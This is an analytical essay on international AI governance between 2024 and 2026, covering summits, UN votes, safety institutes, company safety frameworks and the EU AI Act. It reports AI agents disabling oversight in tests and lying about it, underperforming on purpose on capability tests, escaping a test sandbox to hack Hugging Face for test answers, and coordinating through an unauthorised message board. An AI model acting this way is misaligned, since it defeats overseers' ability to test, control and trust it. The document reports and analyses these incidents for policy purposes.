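Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to protect the supply of the materials, chips and other technology that AI depends on. Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. The State Department said the initiative would reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use that reliance as leverage, and denied that it aimed to isolate any one country.

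In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Britain, India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the five other founders. The news came days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. The signatories promised to act together against economic coercion and supply disruptions, and to protect private investment. According to VOA (2026), they also agreed to stop the theft or smuggling of AI technologies that could pose serious national security risks, and to protect the ports, energy systems and networks that the supply chains rely on.

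The agreement does bear on safety, since model theft and attacks on infrastructure are both routes to catastrophic misuse. But the signatories are protecting AI from outsiders, which does little good if the danger is that a model itself escapes control. VOA's account includes no promise about how the signatories' own models should behave. China quickly objected to the agreement. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming exclusive groupings.

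### The vote on Russia's draft

Appeals to development had united governments better than any others, at least until Russia brought a draft resolution to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. The draft's title concerned support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). In late November 2026 the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to UN press release figures given in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian outlets report 42 abstentions. The Assembly was due to take up the draft in plenary in December.

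Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text. Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports that it has 13 points, including a clause on human rights. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says the text opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, calls for wider access for developing nations and excludes military uses. Leaving out military uses makes agreement easier, and 72news.ru notes that UN discussions on regulating AI weapons had just been delayed until 2028. None of these accounts mentions loss of control, which the panel itself had warned about in September.

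Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western governments objected most to sharing technology and development aid, and used pretexts to delay decisions. The opponents gave other reasons. The United States thought the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before its talks had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote itself proved there was no consensus.

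Chumakov's explanation is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2024, when no country requested a vote on a Chinese resolution calling for much the same help for poorer countries. Access alone probably isn't why Russia lost those 57 votes. The attack on monopolies, the identity of the sponsor and an American government more hostile to the UN are more likely causes, though it is difficult to say how much each contributed. General ill temper in the committee doesn't explain the result either, since only three countries opposed a text on trade and development the same day.

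Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among those that voted in favour, Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) reports. India and Qatar had also joined Washington's San Francisco Declaration that month, so the vote did not simply set the West against everyone else. Governments evidently don't feel they must choose one appeal. It makes sense for a country without a leading developer to accept secure supplies from one side and promises of access from the other.

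### More states, lighter duties?

Guterres's remark about a seat at the table summarizes the case for broad appeals. States without a frontier developer will join talks to get training and computing power, and while there they may also hear about loss of control. Jimoh's analysis of the convention suggests the opposite worry, that governments join because joining requires little of them.

Wider support has mostly come with weaker commitments. The two resolutions of 2024 passed by consensus but bound no one. The human rights treaty would bind its parties, but it had one ratification after two years. A smaller group doesn't necessarily promise more, though. The Carolina Principles and the Bletchley Declaration both had far fewer backers than the New Delhi text, and neither created binding duties. So governments had no firm commitments on catastrophic risk to give up in exchange for wider support.

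The scientific panel is the best argument for breadth. The General Assembly created it by consensus, so the United States could not block it six months later. Europeans had insisted on its independence, which kept developing countries' interest in skills and access from turning it into a development agency. Few of the governments that agreed to the panel were chiefly concerned with catastrophe, but it still put the subject in front of all of them. The panel can't make any of them act, and the same 193 states probably would not have agreed to a body that could.

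Broad participation also requires funding. Zambia abstained on Russia's draft because no one had secured the money for developing and least developed countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. If poorer countries come for access but can't afford to travel to New York, the claim that development keeps them involved will become less convincing. Mexico voted in favour but asked other states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. It had reason to worry, because the whole Assembly had agreed to create the panel, but 57 governments opposed this draft about it.

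## Which arrangements kept working when attention moved elsewhere?

Anthony Downs expected institutions that governments create during an alarm to outlive it, and what happened after the Bletchley summit mostly supports this. While leaders in Paris and New Delhi signed texts that left out catastrophe, scientists kept writing the review that governments had requested at Bletchley. Government institutes were renamed but kept testing models, and about a dozen companies published the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul. The OECD began collecting reports from developers on behalf of the G7. The European Union went furthest, giving companies legal duties that cover weapons misuse and loss of control.

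### A scientific review that narrowed its subject

The International AI Safety Report published an interim version before the Seoul summit in May 2024, then full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio and his team also published two shorter updates in late 2025 because capabilities were changing too fast for an annual report to keep up. Bengio described the October update as a bridge to the next full edition (AAP, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*). *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

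More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Twenty-nine countries (including China, India, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine), the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had the final say over the content.

The United States declined to back the new edition of the review, although its Commerce Department appeared in the 2025 edition and American officials commented on drafts of the new one. It isn't clear whether the officials disliked the content or were following a wider policy, since the United States had just left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The review still came out on schedule, with American academics among its senior advisers.

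The summits had dropped catastrophic risk and kept the other subjects, but the International AI Safety Report did the reverse. Bengio and colleagues cut bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition had covered, from the 2026 edition to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argued that careful analysis was most useful where uncertainty was greatest, and that the new UN panel could take on the broader questions. "Emerging" is a much milder word than "catastrophic", but the change gave weapons misuse and loss of control a larger share of the review.

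The mild wording may also have made the review easier for politicians to support. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword that praised dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments, under which a company promises to adopt a safeguard if its model reaches a given ability. About two weeks later his government hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration does not mention the thresholds or the commitments.

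The 2026 edition reports that criminals and state-linked groups were already misusing AI in cyberattacks, and that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but were acquiring some of them. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and lied about it. Some models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. But agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably get past the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

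Some of this went out of date within months. The evidence in the February edition ends in December 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems the following summer. In the UN press release that September, Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said the three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The incident was still far from the severe scenarios in the February edition. But a yearly review will always describe older models than those developers are testing, and a minister who read only the February edition would have underestimated what agents could do by July.

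The review reaches people who never attend summits. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covers its release at Daystar University in Kenya, months after the New Delhi summit ended.

### Safety institutes under new names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Both still exist, but they have dropped "safety" from their names.

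| Body | Original name | Later name |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| American institute | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) |
| American consortium of companies and researchers | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026) |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

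Three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the institute would concentrate on serious security risks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute lost little of its work on catastrophic risk. Later in 2025 it published tests of whether models could copy themselves onto new machines, which Bengio and colleagues used in their review. It also started a fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The focus on security seems to have protected the British work on both misuse and loss of control, but to have left out the present harms that critics of Bletchley had wanted to add.

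The American change was more substantial. In announcing it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". The renamed center was to examine "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control was not among the examples. The center was also to assess foreign models, and soon published an unflattering evaluation of China's DeepSeek.

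The consortium shows the same preference. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists the consortium's six new task groups. One covers chemical and biological security, but none is devoted to loss of control. The consortium is also supposed to encourage the use of American AI. So American work on weapons misuse continued, but the stated programme no longer includes loss of control.

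American officials kept testing models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess its capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). The power to delay a product launch gives a government more influence than anyone had at Bletchley. But in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models and decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*), so other countries cannot compare their methods with it.

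The international network exists to compare tests. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. This was about 20 months after the network's first meeting. The institute justified the work by saying that trust in AI, and its adoption, depend on understanding how systems behave. In 2023, the argument for testing was that models might help people cause mass harm.

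In 2024, Belfield hoped the network might grow into an international agency that would monitor whether countries kept to agreed safeguards and eventually inspect data centres. The network has no such powers. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, still calls it one of the most tangible results of the summit series, which suggests that the other results were modest.

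The new name may have helped keep the United States in the network. Washington stayed in a network for "measurement" but refused to back a report on "safety". Two cases prove little, though, and joining a technical network is a smaller step than endorsing a list of dangers. The new name also makes the network's purpose vaguer, because "measurement" can cover a model's grasp of Swahili as well as its ability to escape from a test. China has not been a member under either name, but there is at least some Chinese interest in the network's subject. The World Internet Conference group, which has a co-lead in Beijing, put comparable safety evaluations first among its priorities for international coordination.

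### What companies did with their Seoul promises

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati firm G42 did so in the first days of February 2025, at about the same time as governments dropped their own parallel work on thresholds. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reports that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, though it is uncertain how well the frameworks work in practice.

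The list of signatories had grown since Seoul, so the 12 companies that Bengio and colleagues counted can't be read as a compliance rate for the original 16. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates models, keeps its own list, which by the end of 2025 named Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Ten of these had signed at Seoul, and Magic and Nvidia joined later. Six of the original signatories were missing from METR's list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, the only Chinese firm to sign at Seoul. The leading American developers had mostly complied, but the hope that the commitments would spread one model of safety across borders was only partly met.

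Publishing a framework is also easier than making it rigorous. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%, so companies could fix much of the shortfall without developing new practices. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would accept or name the capabilities that would make them pause development.

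The missing pause points matter most, because if a company never says which abilities would make it stop development, outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken its Seoul promise to halt a model that is too dangerous. OpenAI went further in its revised framework of April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be commercially sensible, but it makes one company's caution depend on how cautious its rivals are.

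In 2025 the Future of Life Institute's graders assessed a partly different group of companies and gave none of them better than a D for its plans to keep advanced systems under control. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and SaferAI also favours them, so both probably grade harshly. But the gaps they found are still in the published frameworks, where anyone can check them.

Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* similarly complains that each developer sets its own criteria for which users to trust with the most capable models for cybersecurity work, and decides when to suspend access, with no consistent outside oversight.

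Technical vocabulary has probably helped some arrangements keep working, because engineers can revise a document about capability thresholds every few months without reopening the argument over human extinction. Lawmakers can use the same vocabulary. Under a California law in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a framework and follow it. The law also defines catastrophic risk, which the Bletchley signatories never did, as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

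### The G7's questionnaire

In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima process, which Japan started during its G7 presidency that May. Under the code, developers should look for dangers such as help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber abilities, and models that copy themselves.

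The reporting scheme began in February 2025, when the OECD opened a standard questionnaire for companies to describe how they were applying the code. In April it published the first 20 responses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon took part, as did several Japanese firms, including NEC, NTT and SoftBank, but Meta and xAI did not.

Readers can compare companies' answers more easily than they can compare frameworks that each company designed for itself. But nobody checks the answers, and companies face no penalty for being vague or leaving the scheme. The form also covers watermarks on AI content, research spending and benefits to society, so a company can fill in much of it without mentioning weapons or loss of control. The label "transparency" kept the scheme acceptable to governments and companies with very different worries, but it also made the content less substantial.

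According to Lawfare, the G7 leaders' AI policy has since come full circle, from early enthusiasm to growing concern about safety and back to messages about prosperity. When the leaders aren't worried about safety, OECD staff can still run a form, but it can't achieve much.

### How Europe made loss of control a legal matter

EU negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, five weeks after Bletchley, and the law took effect the following August. Its preamble refers to risks that "international approaches" had identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that repeats the non-binding Bletchley Declaration almost word for word. It also mentions weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The summits later stopped using the Bletchley phrase, but by then it was in the statute.

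The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

These duties are broad, and the code of practice of July 2025 spells out how a company can meet them. Independent experts drafted the code over about ten months, a period that included the Paris summit, while Bengio helped to lead the work on safety. The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

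- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

A company that signs must decide in advance what level of each risk it will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before selling it in Europe. Ministers at Seoul had described almost exactly the danger of a model copying its own weights to an outside server. If that happened, the developer would normally have five days from learning of it to send the AI Office a first report.

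The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. But the duties in the EU AI Act apply to all of them, and a company that doesn't sign the code has to show some other way that it complies. Refusing the code is therefore different from ignoring the Seoul commitments, which have no legal duties behind them.

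The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

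"Systemic risk" sounds like a term from banking supervision. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread AI use on jobs and human autonomy, while the EU uses it for large-scale harm, including harm from a model that escapes control. The dull name has probably protected the work better than any other name in this area, because the Commission can ask a company about loss of control as a matter of routine compliance, without a head of government having to give a speech about it.

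The main weakness is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Biometric Update, all the well-known agent incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. Under the code, signatories are supposed to manage risk throughout a model's development, so the Commission could argue that the duties apply before release, but a company could contest this. Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology at the Commission, told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to the Azerbaijani news site Report (*Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). That judgment looks premature until the Commission has settled how far the exemption goes.

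### Who pays, and who could end them

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Mainly the British government | Britain, by withdrawing its money and staff |
| Institutes and their network | Each government, for its own institute | Each government; any member can leave the network |
| Company frameworks | The companies | Each company, except where the law requires a framework |
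| Hiroshima reporting | The OECD and the companies that answer | The G7 governments, or companies that stop answering |
| EU duties and code | The Commission and developers | The European Parliament and member states, by changing the law |

Most of these arrangements are cheap. The 2026 safety report lists 14 people in its secretariat, nine from the British institute and five from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The British institute costs about £66 million a year, and Congress set aside no more than $10 million for the American one in 2024. These sums are far smaller than what the companies spend on a single data centre, which helps to explain why finance ministries have left the arrangements alone.

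Low costs give these arrangements some protection against budget cuts but not against a government changing its mind, and they depend heavily on Britain. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that the British government commissioned the review. Britain's institute also does much to keep the network going. No law establishes the institute, so a minister could close it as easily as Kyle renamed it.

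A lot also depends on Bengio, who chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and helped draft the European code. His overlapping roles let evidence travel quickly between these bodies, but they also let a hostile government easily argue that one circle of worried scientists is behind all of them.

The European duties cost more than the others and would be the hardest to remove. Companies have to pay for evaluations, reports and incident procedures, which gives them a reason to lobby against the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but the August 2026 date for enforcement against general-purpose models did not change. A new commissioner could enforce the duties weakly, but repealing them would take a proposal from the Commission and votes in both the Parliament and the Council.

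## What put loss of control back on the agenda in 2026?

Scientists, testers and EU officials kept working on loss of control while it was off the summits' agenda, but presidents and prime ministers did not return to the subject until September 2026. By then AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and the heads of leading AI companies were calling for slower development. These events came so close together that it is hard to tell which prompted governments to take up the subject again.

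### From hacking to escape

In spring 2026 the main worry about new models was misuse, especially of their improved hacking abilities. Governments mostly handled this at home. In June American officials ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update.

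The two leading developers went further and raised the possibility of an international slowdown. In June, Anthropic published evidence that its models were writing most of the company's code, and argued that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. The next week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* attributes both statements to fear of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can follow. Neither company was responding to a publicly known accident.

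In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, the new GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, had escaped a closed test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and told the police, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests.

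OpenAI promises in its safety policy to pause development if a model reaches a "critical" level of danger. Several outside experts thought the July episode might have reached that level. OpenAI did not confirm this, but it deactivated the research system and restricted access to it.

On 28 July employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day. Pachocki signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

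The employees wanted to be able to slow down later, a much smaller request than the six-month halt demanded in the 2023 pause letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that they thought every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the means to coordinate. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

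### Washington's request to the G20

On 1 September, five weeks after the employees appealed to Washington for an international effort, a White House official set out the request that G20 members create no new bodies to oversee AI. Stan points out that this was clever because the Americans did not have to defend any rules of their own and only had to persuade others not to create a body that could write them.

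Canada had signalled it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust. That same week the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. The technology ministers meeting in North Carolina nevertheless endorsed the Carolina Principles on 2 September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that every member had agreed, including China and Russia, and called it an "enormous amount of work", according to Eastland.

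The wording is looser than the American request. MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* quotes members as favouring existing sector rules "where appropriate" and reserving new regulation for problems those rules can't address. No sector regulator is responsible for an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory, so a government that wanted new rules on loss of control could claim to be following the principles. It would have more trouble with the principles' call to avoid new regulatory bodies.

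The ministers had known about the Hugging Face break-in for weeks by the time of this meeting, so its outcome suggests that the incidents alone were not enough to change governments' minds.

### Three weeks in September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive still at the company, put the chance of this at more than 10%. Within days Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 16 September António Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026)).

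The companies published their own proposals while diplomats travelled to New York for the General Assembly. Microsoft released a draft code of conduct on 14 September, Anthropic announced a partnership on independent evaluation on 18 September, and OpenAI issued safety proposals on 21 September. These gave governments measures they could adopt in response to a danger they feared. John Kingdon argues that policy change needs a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics.

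### The Call for Control

On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page appeal, published in English as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real systems, and that scientists and executives were warning about the pace. They made three requests:

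- companies should accept mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks;
- governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation;
- UN members should explore an international institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

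The last request brings back the thresholds that ministers had promised at Seoul and dropped in Paris. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but the signatories did not propose any thresholds. They also did not create a new agency or a global testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Only the promise of access for every region would have fit in the New Delhi declaration.

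The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Only ten of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley signed this time. The other ten signatories, such as Norway, Estonia and Moldova, had not signed at Bletchley. None of the 20 is home to a company at the very front of the field. That fits Nathan Sears's theory, in which countries outside the race should find it easiest to speak for humanity.

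Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye signed less than three weeks after the G20 ministers had agreed to avoid new AI regulators. Their governments may have seen no contradiction between declining to create a regulator at home and exploring one at the UN, or different ministries may have handled the two texts. Either way, the promise the United States had secured at the G20 was weak.

Some critics thought the leaders had misunderstood the problem. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that people were losing control of the companies, not the technology. He argued that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and the laws against computer intrusion, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He has a point about the intrusion laws, which would apply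 to the Hugging Face break-in if prosecutors could show that somebody was responsible. But prosecution is of little use if the worst version of the accident cannot be undone.

### The panel's brief

The UN's scientific panel published its brief on AI agents on the same day. The panel's members called the OpenAI episode "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control, and judged that existing safeguards were "unravelling". *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The brief gave delegates an account of the break-in that came from neither OpenAI nor a rival company. The next day, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained in the Assembly that a handful of technology firms were bypassing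 the UN and its panel.

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in 2026, compared with five delegations in 2022. The 2022 debate took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a count from 2025 would be a better baseline for the effect of the summer's incidents.

Some of the 128 speakers focused on issues other than loss of control. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more concerned that the benefits would be spread unevenly and offered to host a global AI hub. Emmanuel Macron wanted every region to have its own computing power and models. He said that France would join the race to build frontier systems and called for the capacity to audit them. Donald Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to Global Times'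 *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

### The Security Council, 23 September

France, which held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026, called the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of control. Britain had convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, and South Korea had planned another for September 2025 (Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025)).

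French diplomats had to show that the subject belonged before the Council, whose job is to keep the peace. They argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, which can be used for both peaceful and harmful ends. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. He said AI capabilities should not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control them, and urged states to write common rules within the UN.

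Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected this. He said that discussion "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that the speed of progress was no reason to pause. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he added that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. In June, his own government had acted forcefully and alone on a dangerous model.

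China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with equal weight on development and security. His position was much closer to the French one than to the American one, but China had not signed the Call for Control two days earlier, and it had accepted the Carolina Principles. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must stay in control but said each state should decide how. Under that approach, an international body would have little to verify.

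The guests were more specific than most of the ministers. Amodei proposed a narrow agreement that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems to verify states' commitments, and common tests with a duty to notify others of serious incidents. Yoshua Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident, because states cannot compare reports without one. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe.

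Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was the least alarmed of the four, although his company had been attacked. He told the Council that it had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. He thought the greatest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he warned against fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery. He proposed open-source tools and compulsory sharing of the full records of what agents do. A government that shared his view could take the July break-in very seriously and still oppose the kind of control Barrot wanted.

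Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed on the same day that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a government website with health statistics and reached non-public files. An Australian review later found that the agent had not accessed any sensitive personal data.

The meeting ended without an agreement or any common limit on the pace of AI development, as RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported.

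### What existed by early December

| Initiative | Backers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | An appeal, still open to new signatories |
| Singapore's proposal for a UN convention on AI safeguards | 58 legislators from 36 countries had endorsed it by 23 November | Supporters were asking the General Assembly to start negotiations |
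| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Non-binding promises on testing, reporting and shutdown |
| Carolina Principles | G20 ministers | Awaiting adoption by leaders in Florida in December |
| General Assembly informal meeting | All UN members | Set for 15 December, to prepare for the Global Dialogue of May 2027 |

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made his proposal to the General Assembly five days after the launch of the Call. He wanted to model technical standards on the work of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and verification on that of the atomic energy agency. He identified distrust between countries as the main obstacle. His plan would begin with comparable tests and cross-border incident reports, which don't require much trust.

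The Paris Declaration of 9 November is the most detailed text of the autumn. Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone signed it, as did five countries that had already signed the Call (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway). The nine companies that signed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The French presidency published its own version as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a title closer to that of the September appeal.

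The text explicitly mentions loss of control, alongside cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". The incidents of 2026 happened at this stage, which the EU's AI Act barely covers. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and agreed to publish the less sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format.

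Other passages are weaker. On reporting, according to Government.nl, the signatories recognise the value of sharing "timely information" about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A company in OpenAI's position in July could have said nothing for another month without breaking this promise.

By early December, no government had accepted a binding international limit on developing or testing frontier models. The proposed institution did not exist, and nobody had set the thresholds at which it would convene states. Talks between Washington and Beijing proceeded separately, and Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House the day after the Council met.

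### Did the incidents do it?

The events of the summer only partly fit Thomas Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The actual damage was small, and more than two months passed between the intrusion in Australia and Albanese's announcement.

The best evidence that the incidents mattered is how UN discussions changed after the July disclosure. When the Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July, shortly before the disclosure, Anthropic and OpenAI had already called for an international brake, and the most capable models had already alarmed Washington. Yet *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that the leading UN speakers talked mainly about child safety, deepfakes and misinformation on the first day. Rein Tammsaar, a co-chair, called the risks "very real" but cautioned governments not to "stop the innovation". Eleven weeks after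 the Dialogue opened, the Security Council was discussing loss of control.

France's own statements changed too. At the Council's debate in September 2025, its delegate called AI "the major technological revolution of our century" and emphasised its use for peace and the common good, according to the United Nations. A year later, Barrot invoked the atom. The incidents can't explain all of this change, since South Korea held the presidency in 2025 and France chose the subject in 2026.

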